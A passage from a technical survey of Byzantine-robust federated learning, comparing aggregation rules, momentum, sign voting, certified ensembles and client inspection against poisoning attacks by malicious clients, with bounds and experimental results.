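Allouah and colleagues prove upper bounds on κ for four of the rules. The bound for centred clipping comes from *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). It assumes that the server sets τ from the true average and variance of the honest updates, which the server does not know. In the table, r = f/(n − 2f) and δ = f/n.

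| Rule | Proven bound on κ | n = 10, f = 2, ignoring constants | n = 10, f = 2, with constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 4/9 | 2.7 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 4/3 | 8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 16/9 | 7.1 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 16/9 | 7.1 |
| Centred clipping | 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))) | 1 | 4 |
| Lower bound for any rule | r | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Krum's bound is better than the medians' if the constants are ignored but worse if they are included, so the bounds do not settle which is better. The bounds for the trimmed mean and centred clipping fall towards zero as the malicious fraction does, whereas Krum and both medians keep a κ of at least 1/3 however many honest clients there are.

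If half of 1,000 honest clients send −1 and the other half send 1, the average of their values is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Suppose one malicious client also sends 1. Now 501 of the 1,001 values are 1, so the median, the geometric median and Krum all output 1, an error as large as the honest clients' standard deviation. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end and outputs 1/999.

The same weakness appears without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues call the medians and Krum "middle-seekers" and show that they can converge to the wrong point whenever the middle of the honest updates differs from the average. In one example, a skewed distribution has mean 1.5 and median about 1.26, and adding clients does not remove the difference. They also trained a digit classifier with 16 honest clients whose data all came from the same distribution. Each digit class was half as common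 as the one before, so the two most common classes made up about three quarters of the data. Each client used one example at a time, so most gradients in a round came from those two classes. The two medians and Krum reached only about 75% accuracy, which is what a model gets by learning only two classes. The trimmed mean and centred clipping were not limited in this way. With large batches, each gradient mixes many classes, and Karimireddy and colleagues think the middle-seekers may then be good enough for standard image recognition.

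A low κ does not guarantee good accuracy either, because κ describes the worst possible set of vectors, and a real attack may produce a milder one. Allouah and colleagues trained on handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and tested five attacks. The clients' data differed strongly, which makes the task much harder. Under the most damaging attack for each rule, accuracy was 58% with the geometric median, 27% with the trimmed mean, 19% with the coordinate-wise median and 10% with Krum, against 98% without malicious clients. The two medians have the same bound but ended nearly 40 points apart, and the trimmed mean, which has the lowest bound of the four, ended about 30 points below the geometric median. Scoring a rule by its worst attack is sensible because the attacker chooses the attack, but the score covers only the attacks tested. González and colleagues built the same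 measure into their testing library.

### A small error, repeated every round

In the example with ten updates, the median was off by 0.05. This hardly matters early in training, when the honest gradients average 1.0 and the server uses 0.95, because the weight still moves in the right direction at almost the right speed.

Near the end of training, the average honest update approaches zero, but individual honest updates still vary because each client draws a random batch. They might range from −0.2 to 0.2. If the two malicious clients match the lowest honest value, the median is −0.05 and the weight keeps moving when it should stop. It settles only where the honest updates average 0.05, which makes the median zero. The honest noise largely cancels over time because its direction changes each round, but the malicious clients always push the weight the same way.

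Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule without a memory can avoid this. The theorem covers every method whose output would stay the same if someone shuffled the clients' names in each round, including both medians, the trimmed mean and Krum. For any such method there is a well-behaved problem, with a single minimum and clients whose data all come from the same distribution, on which the expected loss after t rounds exceeds the minimum by at least an amount proportional to

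δσ²/c

where σ² is the variance of a client's gradient noise and c measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The theorem requires the number of malicious clients to be at least 4(1 + log t). A flatter loss makes the damage worse. In a single round, a few gradients that lean one way look like ordinary noise. The server can recognise them as an attack only if it can see that they come from the same clients every time.

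### Hiding within the honest spread

The attack known as "a little is enough", which Baruch and colleagues published in 2019, is built on this idea. The malicious clients estimate the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of the honest values for each entry j, and all of them send

μⱼ − z · σⱼ

A larger z does more damage per round but is easier to filter out. The original recipe picks z so that enough honest clients lie even further out than the malicious ones. With 25 clients, 11 of them malicious, a majority is 13, so the attackers need two honest values beyond their own. If the 14 honest values follow a bell curve, about two of them will lie more than 1.06 standard deviations below the mean, so z is 1.06. The two lowest values, which look the most suspicious, then come from honest clients, and the next 11 come from the attackers. The last of these 11 is the thirteenth value overall, which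 is the median.

*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) measured the damage on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The experiment used ten clients, three of them malicious, with all data from the same distribution. Each client computed one gradient per round for 2,000 rounds. Without an attack, accuracy was about 78% under every rule. Under "a little is enough", it was 10%, the same as random guessing, with the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and centred clipping. The attackers were strong because they knew the honest updates and searched for the z, up to 2, that pushed the rule's output furthest from the honest average. Ergisi and colleagues also helped the five rules by first averaging each update with its nearest neighbours.

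Inner-product manipulation, which Xie and colleagues introduced and which some papers call "fall of empires", is simpler still. Each malicious client sends

−ε · μ

where μ is the average honest update. The name refers to the inner product of the server's result with the true gradient. It is positive when a step reduces the loss, and the attackers want to make it negative.

The attack reverses a plain average only when ε is large. With seven honest clients and three malicious clients that each send −εμ, setting ε = 0.1 gives an average of (7 − 0.3)/10 = 0.67 times μ, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. With ε = 100, the average is −29.3 times μ, and training collapses. Robust rules can handle a large ε because such long vectors stand out. A small ε can be more dangerous to them, because a vector near zero lies in the middle of the honest updates when the gradient noise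 is much larger than μ. If the rule then outputs a vector close to −0.1μ, the model moves backwards.

In tests by Ergisi and colleagues, the small version of the attack lowered accuracy from 78% to about 72% under the five robust rules and to 75% under the plain average. The loss was mild, but slightly larger with the defences than without them. With ε = 100, accuracy fell to 10% under the plain average but stayed at about 77% under both medians, the trimmed mean and Krum. A server that chose its rule from tests of only one version could easily choose wrongly.

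### More entries, more room to hide

A model with a million weights gives the attacker more room than the one-number examples suggest. Suppose the honest values in each of an update's d entries vary independently around their mean with standard deviation σ. The squared deviations add up over the entries, so an honest update typically lies about σ√d from the honest average, and two honest updates lie about 1.4σ√d apart. With a million entries, these distances are about 1,000σ and 1,400σ.

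A malicious client can use this distance in two ways. It can shift every entry by slightly less than σ, as in "A Little Is Enough" with z below 1. Its update is then closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum will tend to select it. Alternatively, it can copy the honest average in every entry but one and shift that entry by almost 1,000σ. The update's distance from the honest ones is still ordinary, but one weight changes by a huge amount. Rules that check only a vector's overall distance from the others allow both attacks.

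The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean rule out the second attack. Allouah and colleagues prove their κ bound for each entry separately, so an entry with a small honest variance can have only a small error. Neither rule prevents the first attack, because an attacker can repeat a shift that is harmless in one entry across all the others, and together the shifts can change the model's behaviour. κ doesn't depend on d, the number of entries, but it multiplies the honest variance, which is summed over all the entries and so grows with the size of the model.

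### Momentum, and a reference from the last round

Karimireddy and colleagues reply to these attacks by giving both the clients and the server a memory. An honest client no longer sends its latest gradient gₜ but a running average of all its gradients, called momentum:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ

With β = 0.9, the latest gradient has a weight of a tenth, and the weight of older ones falls by a tenth each round. Noise from separate batches is independent, so it mostly averages out. If the model changes little over these rounds, the variance of the noise falls to (1 − β)/(1 + β), or about 1/19, of its original value, and the standard deviation to less than a quarter. In the ten-client example, the honest spread would shrink from 0.12 to about 0.03. To stay within that spread, the attackers would have to send roughly 0.95 instead of 0.8, and the median would be off by about 0.01 instead of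 0.05. Averaging does not change a push that is the same every round, so an attacker gains nothing from it.

Momentum works with any rule whose squared error stays within a constant times δρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates. For such rules, and with all data from the same distribution, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient over T rounds falls roughly as

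√((σ²/T) · (1/n + δ))

The error now goes to zero as training continues, which no rule without memory can achieve. Adding clients reduces the first term but not the second, which depends on the malicious fraction. The proof also requires β to approach 1 in long training runs, so that the remaining noise keeps shrinking.

Centred clipping fits this scheme because momentum changes slowly. The last round's result is usually close to the honest average in this one, so honest updates differ little from it. If every honest update lies within the radius τ of the reference, clipping does not change the honest updates, and a malicious fraction δ can move the result by at most δτ. The general proof allows for honest updates that sometimes fall outside the radius. It holds only up to δ = 0.1, with a constant of 4,000 in front of δρ², so at δ = 0.1 it allows a squared error 400 times ρ². The proof establishes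 how the error scales, but its bound is too loose to give a useful estimate of the error's size. The bound by Wang and colleagues is far tighter, with κ = 1 at δ = 0.1, and holds for any malicious fraction below one half, provided the server has the ideal radius.

The memory helps only if the same clients are malicious in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the malicious set could change each round, the lower bound would apply even to methods with memory. They suggest registering participants in advance so that an attacker cannot keep returning under new names. A consortium of hospitals can do this. A phone that takes part only once has no earlier gradients to average, so client momentum offers little when the server draws new phones every round.

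Centred clipping compares each update only with v, which the server can publish, whereas the medians, the trimmed mean and Krum compare updates with one another. Each client could therefore clip its own update and send it through secure aggregation, and Karimireddy and colleagues describe a single pass of clipping as compatible with secure aggregation. However, a malicious client would skip the clipping, so the server would still need some way to check each update's distance from v without seeing the update.

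### Does the reply hold?

Karimireddy and colleagues tested their method by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. They ran four attacks: "a little is enough", inner-product manipulation, flipped labels and a fault that corrupts the bits of the update. Momentum generally improved all the aggregation rules, most of all against the first two attacks. Centred clipping did best in almost every case, and against those two attacks it came very close to training without attackers. They report these results only as curves, each from two runs. For "a little is enough", they give the number of malicious clients as 5 in one place and 11 in another. The value they state for the attack's parameter z, 1.06, matches 11, which would make the result more impressive.

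Ergisi and colleagues measured the benefit. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the "a little is enough" attack, again with three malicious clients out of ten and data from the same distribution. In the last two rows, clients take ten local training steps before sending their updates.

| Training | No attack | Plain average, attacked | Five robust rules, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no momentum | 78% | 10% | 10% |
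| One step, momentum | 78% | 46% | 48–55% |
| Ten steps, no momentum | 85–86% | 51% | 54–58% |
| Ten steps, momentum | 85% | 79% | 80–81% |

Momentum clearly helps, and together with local steps it recovers most of the lost accuracy. Local steps probably also help by reducing noise, since an update from ten batches is less noisy than an update from one. The choice of rule matters much less. In the last row, the plain average is within about two points of the robust rules, and this gap may be chance, since the table doesn't give the number of runs. Nearly all the protection against this attack therefore comes from reducing the spread of honest updates. A robust rule is still necessary, because three clients that send −100μ reduce the plain average's accuracy to 10% in every row.

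The same large attack also defeats centred clipping. With momentum, accuracy under centred clipping fell to 10% with one local step and 38% with ten, while the other four rules kept it at 76–77% and 84–85% respectively. Ergisi and colleagues used a radius of 10 and three passes, so three malicious clients out of ten can move the result by up to 3 in each pass, a large shift if honest updates are much shorter. An error can also carry over, since the result becomes the next round's reference. A smaller radius might have prevented the collapse. Karimireddy and colleagues shrink the radius τ by a factor of 1 − β when clients use this form of momentum, whereas Ergisi and colleagues report one radius for all their tests. However, Karimireddy and colleagues also found accuracy stable for radii from 0.1 to 1,000, though the newer tests give reason to doubt that this holds against all attacks.

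Wang and colleagues also saw clipping fail when malicious updates were large, especially when there were many malicious clients or the clients' data differed greatly. They point out that clipping's earlier successes were against updates no larger than the honest ones. Their calculations show that even with the ideal radius, the result shifts towards the attackers, because clipping shortens a distant update but never discards it. In the ten-client example, the ideal radius is 0.28, and repeated clipping settles at 0.93 whether the attackers send −29 or −29 million. If all malicious clients send the same distant vector, the formula by Wang and colleagues gives a squared error of f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance. This equals the lower bound on the worst-case error of any rule, but distant vectors are not the worst case, and a rule that drops them avoids this error. Wang and colleagues propose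 a rule that ignores every update beyond the radius, which again depends on estimating the radius well.

Ergisi and colleagues propose a rule that lowers the weight of updates with near-identical neighbours, on the grounds that colluding clients tend to send copies of one vector while honest clients do not. Without momentum and with one local step, it kept 77% accuracy under the "a little is enough" attack, where the five standard rules fell to 10%. However, all malicious clients in this attack send the same vector, which is exactly the pattern the rule penalises. Attackers who added some random variation to their updates might escape it. Ergisi and colleagues leave the best attack against their rule, and any proof of its robustness, to later work.

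For the standard rules, momentum solves only the part of the problem that comes from random batches. When Ergisi and colleagues gave the clients very different data, the five rules with momentum reached only 10–25% accuracy under the "a little is enough" attack, compared with 57–77% without an attack. A hospital that treats mainly children will send a different gradient from the others in every round. Averaging over time preserves that difference, so an attacker can still hide malicious updates within the spread of honest ones.

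## Voting: on signs, on models and on clients

The rules in the previous section all depend on the size of the updates, and attackers exploit this by sending vectors just small enough to pass as honest. A majority vote ignores size because each client sends only the sign of each entry in its update. The server then moves every weight by the same small amount, up or down according to the majority. *SIGNSGD with Majority Vote Is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) proposed the method for machines in a data centre, where it saves communication and limits the harm one faulty machine can do.

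### One client, one vote per weight

If g_ij is client i's gradient for weight j, the server's rule is

w_j ← w_j − η · sign( Σᵢ sign(g_ij) )

In each round of signSGD, every client computes a gradient on a random batch of its data and sends the sign of each entry, +1 or −1. The server adds up the signs and sends back the sign of each total, and all clients then move their weights by the step size η. In a variant called Signum, clients send the signs of their momentum instead of their latest gradient.

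In the first example of a corrupted average, nine honest clients sent values near 1, and one malicious client sent −59 to bring the average to −5. Under a vote, the honest clients send +1 and the malicious client sends −1, so the honest side wins nine to one. The result would be the same if the malicious client's gradient were −59 million. An attacker that wins a vote still moves the weight by only η in that round. With η = 0.0001, the default that Bernstein and colleagues recommend, an attacker must win 1,000 rounds in a row to shift a weight by 0.1.

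A sign takes one bit, whereas a gradient entry normally takes 32, and the server's reply also uses one bit per entry. When Bernstein and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large photo collection, voting cut training time by about 25% for the same number of passes over the data, but the final accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary averaging.

The server also needs only the sum of the signs, which secure aggregation can supply, but something must prevent a client from submitting −59 instead of −1.

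### How often the majority is wrong

A vote finds the right direction only if honest clients can detect it through the noise in their gradients. For a given weight, let g be the true gradient and σ the standard deviation of one client's estimate. The signal-to-noise ratio is S = |g|/σ. With n clients, of which a fraction δ are malicious, Bernstein and colleagues prove that

P(the vote picks the wrong sign) ≤ 1 / ((1 − 2δ) · √n · S)

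For 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and S = 1, the bound is 1/(0.6 × 10 × 1), or about 0.17. With the same clients and S = 0.1, the bound is about 1.7, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

The proof is based on the number of correct votes. If the noise is symmetric and has a single peak, an honest client picks the right sign with a probability of at least 0.79 when S = 1. A malicious client that always reverses its sign is then right at most 21% of the time. At these probabilities, the 100 clients cast about 67 correct votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. The vote fails only if the number drops to 50 or below, which is more than four standard deviations under the average. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and variance, puts the probability of this at no more than 1/19, or about 5%. The 17% comes from further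 simplifications that shorten the formula.

Both figures are very conservative. If the noise follows a bell curve, the true probability at S = 1 is below one in a million. At S = 0.1 the risk is substantial, because an honest client picks the right sign only 54% of the time. The 100 clients cast about 52 correct votes on average, so the vote ends wrong or tied about 35% of the time.

Low ratios are normal in practice. Bernstein and colleagues tracked the ratio S while training the smaller classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. By about the fortieth pass over the data, S had fallen below 1.15 for every weight, and it stayed there.

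Training can still make progress, because a wrong vote costs little where the gradient is small. Moving a weight the wrong way does damage in proportion to |g|. Multiplying |g| by the probability of a wrong vote gives at most

σ / ((1 − 2δ) · √n)

in which the signal-to-noise ratio no longer appears. The malicious clients increase this cost by a factor of 1/(1 − 2δ), which is 1.7 when they make up 20% of the clients, 5 at 40% and 50 at 49%. Put differently, the bound for 100 clients with 20 malicious ones equals the bound for 36 honest clients.

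The remaining error depends on the noise σ, so training can stall once the gradients become small compared with it. Bernstein and colleagues avoid this by using larger batches for longer runs. Their convergence theorem for training with malicious clients assumes that each client's batch contains as many examples as there are rounds, so a run of 10,000 rounds would need 10,000 examples per client in every round. They acknowledge that this may be more than the machines can handle, and leave a proof for small batches with attackers to later work.

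### Attackers who know the right answer

The proof covers only what Bernstein and colleagues call blind multiplicative adversaries. Such a client computes an honest gradient and multiplies each entry by a number that it must choose before seeing the gradient. It can rescale the gradient, randomise the signs or reverse them all. Reversal is the most harmful of these, but a client that reverses every sign still votes correctly wherever noise had already flipped the sign.

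Attackers who know the correct sign never vote for it by mistake, as blind attackers sometimes do. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, S = 0.1 and bell-curve noise, the 80 honest clients cast about 43 correct votes and 37 wrong ones on average. Twenty blind attackers add about 9 correct votes and 11 wrong ones, so the correct sign leads by 52 to 48. Twenty informed attackers all vote for the wrong sign, which then leads by 57 to 43. The vote ends wrong or tied about 95% of the time under the informed attack, compared with 35% under the blind one.

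The attackers can do this without seeing the honest gradients. Twenty colluding clients can average their own gradients, which gives them the right sign about 67% of the time, and then all vote for the opposite sign. This alone raises the failure rate to about 64%.

The claim that majority vote tolerates up to 50% malicious clients therefore holds only for blind attackers. Informed attackers win on average unless correct votes from honest clients make up more than half of all votes. With 20% malicious clients, each honest client would have to be right more than 62.5% of the time, which requires S to be above about 0.32. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that cooperating attackers could control the vote, and present the method as protection against less malign faults such as network errors.

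The lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues for rules without memory also applies to plain signSGD, because shuffling the clients' names doesn't change the vote count. Signum avoids that bound because it uses momentum. Momentum also reduces the noise, which raises S.

### When most clients point the wrong way honestly

The second premise concerns the shape of the noise. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a gradient entry that equals +50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its average is +4.1, but its sign is negative nine times out of ten. Likewise, if one client holds +50 and nine hold −1, the mean is +4.1 but the vote is nine to one for the negative sign, so the weight moves the wrong way even without an attacker.

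With an odd number of clients, the winning sign is the sign of the coordinate-wise median, so the vote, like the median, can be wrong when the median of the honest values differs from their mean. When a skewed gradient distribution favors the wrong sign, adding clients from that distribution makes the wrong sign more likely to win.

Larger batches can help. If each client averages 128 draws from this distribution before taking the sign, the sign is wrong about once in 6,000 times. Averages of many independent draws tend towards a bell curve, which is symmetric and has a single peak. For ResNet-18 with batches of 128, Bernstein and colleagues plotted the gradients of three randomly chosen weights at three points early in training, and all the plots were close to the assumed shape. This evidence is limited, but it agrees with what theory predicts for random batches.

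It does not extend to clients with different data. If one hospital's gradient is +50 in every batch and nine others' are −1, the ten votes are the same at any batch size. The result depends on how many clients would benefit from raising a weight, not on how much each would benefit, so a minority always loses, even when it has much more to gain.

### Tests on seven machines

For their main robustness test, Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven machines, using momentum. Malicious machines computed their signs correctly and sent the opposite. The model still learned when three of the seven machines (43%) were malicious, although training was slightly unstable until the experimenters lowered the learning rate. The test goes beyond the theorem, which assumes very large batches and no momentum, but the attackers were the blind ones that the theorem covers.

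A second test compared the vote with Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that selects several updates and averages them instead of choosing one. Seven machines trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without momentum. Some malicious machines multiplied their gradients by −10, and others multiplied them by 10 and randomised the signs. With more than two malicious machines, Multi-Krum failed completely, while accuracy under the vote declined more gradually.

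The comparison's setup favours the vote. Multi-Krum requires n to exceed 2f + 2, so it can tolerate at most two malicious clients among seven, and it failed outside that limit. Taking signs also cancels the effect of multiplying by 10. Neither experiment included colluding attackers that concentrate on the weights where honest clients are most evenly divided.

### Repairs to the sign vote

Two common repairs try to recover the information about size that is lost when clients send only signs. In error feedback, a client stores the part of its gradient that its vote did not express and adds it to the next gradient. For example, a client that draws +50 and votes +1 carries over 49, so it will keep voting +1 for the next 24 rounds even if every new gradient is −1. Over time, its votes reflect its average gradient, which fixes the example of a single lopsided gradient.

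Error feedback does not help ten clients with fixed but different gradients. The client with +50 already votes +1 in every round and cannot vote more strongly, and the votes of the nine clients with −1 already equal their gradients. Letting clients attach a size to their votes would fix this, but a malicious client could then claim any size. Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024) raise another objection to correcting for discarded gradients in *FedSECA*. If some clients are malicious, the stored error contains a poisoned part, which accumulates over the rounds until it dominates.

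Randomised signs handle the case of ten different clients. Suppose no honest entry is larger than B. A client with gradient g votes +1 with probability (1 + g/B)/2 and −1 otherwise, so its average vote is g/B and the average total is proportional to the true sum. With B = 50, the client that holds +50 always votes +1, and each client that holds −1 votes +1 with probability 0.49. The total is positive in 48% of rounds, negative in 27% and tied in the rest. The weight moves in the right direction on average, but with a lot of noise.

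Randomising the votes removes some of the protection against malicious clients. The votes of honest clients with small gradients nearly cancel out, whereas a malicious client votes −1 every time, which on average has the same effect as reporting a gradient of −50. If one such client joins the ten, the average total falls from +0.82 to −0.18. A randomised vote therefore limits an attacker to the range from −B to B, as an average of clipped values does, but loses the plain vote's advantage of treating a reported gradient of −50 the same as one of −1.

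FedSECA keeps the signs and changes the weight of each client's vote. For every pair of clients, the server takes the share of entries in which their signs agree and subtracts the share in which they disagree. To get a client's weight, it takes the number of clients with which this result is positive, counting the client itself, subtracts the number with which it is negative, and divides by the total number of clients. It sets negative weights to zero. Suppose seven honest clients agree with one another, and three malicious clients agree among themselves but disagree with the seven. Each honest client gets a weight of (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, and each malicious client gets 0.

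The server then averages only the gradient values with the winning sign. This lets the size of the values affect the result again, so before averaging, the server scales any update longer than the median down to the median length, caps each entry at the median size for that entry and discards the smallest 90% of each client's entries.

Benjamin and colleagues removed these parts one at a time in tests on CIFAR-10, with the data split among five clients and two malicious clients. The table gives F1 scores, which measure classification quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

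| Version | A little is enough | Inner-product manipulation | Flipped labels | Scaled-up updates | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FedSECA | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Equal votes | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| No limits on size, no discarded entries | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

The weighted vote is decisive against inner-product manipulation, where attackers reverse the whole update. It makes no difference against "a little is enough" or against scaling. The limits on size and the discarding of small entries defeat those two attacks, but they also lower the score without an attack from 0.88 to 0.81.

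An attacker could probably also keep its voting weight by copying the likely honest sign in most entries and voting against it in the rest. Two clients whose signs match in 60% of entries have a positive result of 0.2, which counts as much as perfect agreement.

In a test with 64 clients, FedSECA still worked when 48% of them were malicious but failed above 50%. It resisted every attack tested on satellite images, but on photographs of skin lesions it scored lower than the plain average. FedSECA compares every pair of clients, which takes about 2,000 comparisons for 64 clients and 50 million for 10,000, so Benjamin and colleagues recommend it for consortia of fewer than 100 institutions. The server must also see each client's signs, which secure aggregation would hide.

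Clients can also vote on the weights themselves. In *Federated Learning via Plurality Vote* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2021), clients train models whose weights take only two or three possible values. The server combines these models by a weighted vote, and the finished model is small enough for devices with limited resources. The paper reports that this approach converges faster than methods that compress the updates.

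### Models that vote on each prediction

Other defences use voting for different decisions, and the word "majority" then refers to something else in each case.

| Who votes | On what | What the defence needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, by sign | The direction of each weight | An honest majority against blind attackers, a larger one against informed attackers |
| Models, each trained by a group of clients | The label of one input | A lead of more than twice the number of groups with a malicious client |
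| Clients acting as inspectors | Whether to accept an update or a model | An honest majority among the inspectors |
| Clients with unequal votes | How much each update counts | Honest clients holding most of the voting weight |

Robust aggregation rules limit how far malicious clients can move a model's weights, but a small movement may still change a prediction. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, give a guarantee about the prediction itself. They train many separate models, each with a different random sample of clients, so a malicious client can corrupt only the models it helped to train. For each input, every model predicts a label, and the most frequent label becomes the final prediction.

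In the version by Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, each client belongs to exactly one group. The server assigns it by applying a hash function to its user ID, which the client cannot change after registering. This makes the guarantee simple to calculate. Suppose that, without malicious clients, label y gets the most votes, n_y, and label z comes second with n_z. The ensemble's prediction stays the same with up to

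m* = ⌊(n_y − n_z − t)/2⌋

malicious clients, where the brackets mean rounding down. The number t is 1 if z comes before y in the list of labels and 0 otherwise, because ties go to the earlier label.

In an example with 100 groups, each group's model classifies the same handwritten digit. Seventy models predict 7, twenty predict 1 and ten predict something else. In the worst case, a malicious client changes its group's vote from 7 to 1, which reduces the lead of 50 by two. With 24 malicious clients, each in a different group, the vote is 46 to 44 and the prediction is still 7. With 25, the vote is 45 to 45 and the tie goes to 1. The formula gives the same limit: (70 − 20 − 1)/2 = 24.5, rounded down to 24.

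The guarantee holds for any attack, including a backdoor, because it assumes that a single malicious client completely controls its group's model. Each group must use a fixed random seed, so that a group without malicious clients would always train the same model. The same reasoning can be applied in reverse after training. If the vote is 70 to 20 and at most 24 clients were malicious, an ensemble trained without malicious clients would also have predicted 7.

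An unchanged prediction may still be wrong, so Cao and colleagues report certified accuracy. This is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and whose limit m* is at least the assumed number of malicious clients. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, certified accuracy on handwritten digits was 81% when 100 clients were malicious. In the 2021 paper, 500 models, each trained by a random sample of ten clients, gave 88% with 20 malicious clients.

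The different group designs explain why the second figure stops at so few attackers. If 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious, a random sample of ten contains at least one of them 18% of the time, so the winning label must lead by more than 37 percentage points. With 100 malicious clients, about 65% of the samples would contain at least one, and no lead would be large enough. When each client belongs to only one of 500 groups, 100 malicious clients can corrupt at most a fifth of the models, and a lead of just over 40 points is always enough.

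The vote depends on a majority of groups rather than a majority of clients. With 500 groups, 250 malicious clients could control half of the models although they make up only a quarter of the clients. Using more groups would raise the number of malicious clients needed, but each model would then learn from fewer clients. Cao and colleagues point out that training places no more load on the clients than usual if each belongs to one group. Prediction takes much more computation, though, because it requires running all 500 models.

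Each group can train with a plain average, so the server doesn't need to compare individual updates, and secure aggregation could hide them within the group's sum. With about two clients per group, though, the sum would hide very little.

Another design skips joint training and has each client answer queries with its own model. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies this design when fewer than half of the clients may send false answers, and a different set may do so for each query. Each client returns a probability for every label, and the server combines the answers with a rule such as the trimmed mean. The result can be close to the honest clients' average and still rank a different label first. If that average gives two labels 50% and 49%, an error of one percentage point in each can reverse their order.

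Dhasade and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean still gives the honest clients' combined answer if the margin between the top two labels is large compared with the disagreement among clients. With 17 clients, four of them malicious, the guarantee requires a margin of about 5.6 times the standard deviation of the clients' answers on the label they disagree about most. The margin cannot exceed 1, so this standard deviation must be below about 0.18. They get better results by training a neural network to combine the answers while simulated attackers corrupt some of them. With the trimmed mean added, the network classified 51% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the worst of five attacks, compared with 46% for a network with neither protection.

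### Clients that vote on whether to accept an update

Clients hold data that the server lacks, so they can test a proposed model before the server adopts it. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024) uses this to search for backdoors. In each round, the server sends all submitted models to the participating clients. Each client runs the models on its own data and marks each one as harmless or suspicious. The server discards the models that fail the vote and averages the rest.

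The inspection would normally reveal clients' updates to one another. CrowdGuard therefore runs it in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Others can also verify which program is running there. The server's part runs in such an area too, so the program can compare all the updates without the server or other clients being able to read any individual one. This protection depends on trusting the hardware. Rieger and colleagues exclude attacks that extract data from the sealed areas, although researchers have demonstrated several.

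Ordinary accuracy does not reveal a backdoor, so the program records the output of every layer in each model for the client's examples, measures how far each model has moved from the current global model and looks for statistical outliers. If it finds any, it splits the models into two clusters, marks the smaller cluster as suspicious and repeats the test on the rest.

Malicious clients can still influence their votes by feeding false data to the program, which makes a simple majority vote fragile. If 49 of 100 clients approve every poisoned model, one mistaken vote among the 51 honest clients produces a tie. CrowdGuard therefore treats each client's full list of votes as one ballot. The server divides the ballots into two clusters, drops the smaller one and adopts the most common ballot in the larger one. If most ballots come from honest clients, their occasional mistakes then matter much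 less.

CrowdGuard identified every model correctly in the standard test on CIFAR-10, which had 20 clients, nine of them malicious, and very different data on each client. The backdoor never worked, and ordinary accuracy stayed at 62%, the same as without an attack. Under the same conditions, the coordinate-wise median stopped the backdoor but reduced ordinary accuracy to 10%, while with Krum the backdoor worked every time. CrowdGuard also identified every model correctly when 49 of 100 clients were malicious. It failed only in the first round of training from random weights, when it accepted all the models, but the backdoor still did not work.

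Rieger and colleagues also tested BaFFLe, an earlier system in which clients judge the combined model by its final predictions. The backdoor worked 80% of the time against BaFFLe and never against CrowdGuard. CrowdGuard's perfect scores come from its developers' own experiments. These included attackers that trained their models to avoid detection, but an independent attacker might find a weakness the developers missed. Inspecting 20 models inside the sealed area took about 30 seconds per client.

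A majority of the inspectors must be honest in each round. If the server picks 50 inspectors at random from 1,000 clients, of whom 200 are malicious, it will almost always get an honest majority. With 400 malicious clients, about 9% of draws will lack an honest majority, even though 60% of all clients are honest.

*Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the server with a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Randomly chosen clients propose updates, and other clients test the combined update on their own data and vote to accept or reject it. All participants deposit money as a stake. Voters in the majority receive the stakes of those in the minority, and proposers lose their stakes if the majority rejects the combined update.

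Dong and colleagues tested the system on loan defaults and chest X-rays and report that it maintained performance under attack. However, voters are paid for agreeing with the majority, so a malicious majority would collect the honest voters' stakes. The clients judge only the combined update, so one poisoned contribution can also make honest proposers lose their work and deposits. The clients' tests are also likely to miss a backdoor.

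### Votes weighted by reputation

Reputation systems give more votes to clients whose past updates looked good. FedQV (Chu and Laoutaris, 2024) combines this with quadratic voting. A client's reputation determines its budget of credits, and its votes determine how much its update counts in the aggregate. Casting v votes uses v² credits, so a client with 16 credits can cast four votes, and a client with a large budget cannot dominate as easily as it could if each vote used one credit.

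Honest clients must hold most of the voting weight, which they may not do even if they are the majority. A few malicious clients with excellent reputations could outvote many honest newcomers, and an attacker can earn a good reputation by behaving well before sending malicious updates. Honest clients with unusual data may earn poor reputations if the system judges updates by their similarity to the rest.

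Quadratic voting also makes false identities more useful. One client that spends 16 credits gets four votes, but 16 accounts that spend one credit each get 16 votes. Dhasade and colleagues note that such voting schemes typically assume fixed client identities or some control over the training process. A consortium of named hospitals can provide fixed identities. If the clients are phones, the server would need a way to stop one person from registering many devices, and most phones take part too rarely to earn a reputation.

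## When honest clients differ: why robust rules fail, and the limit on any rule

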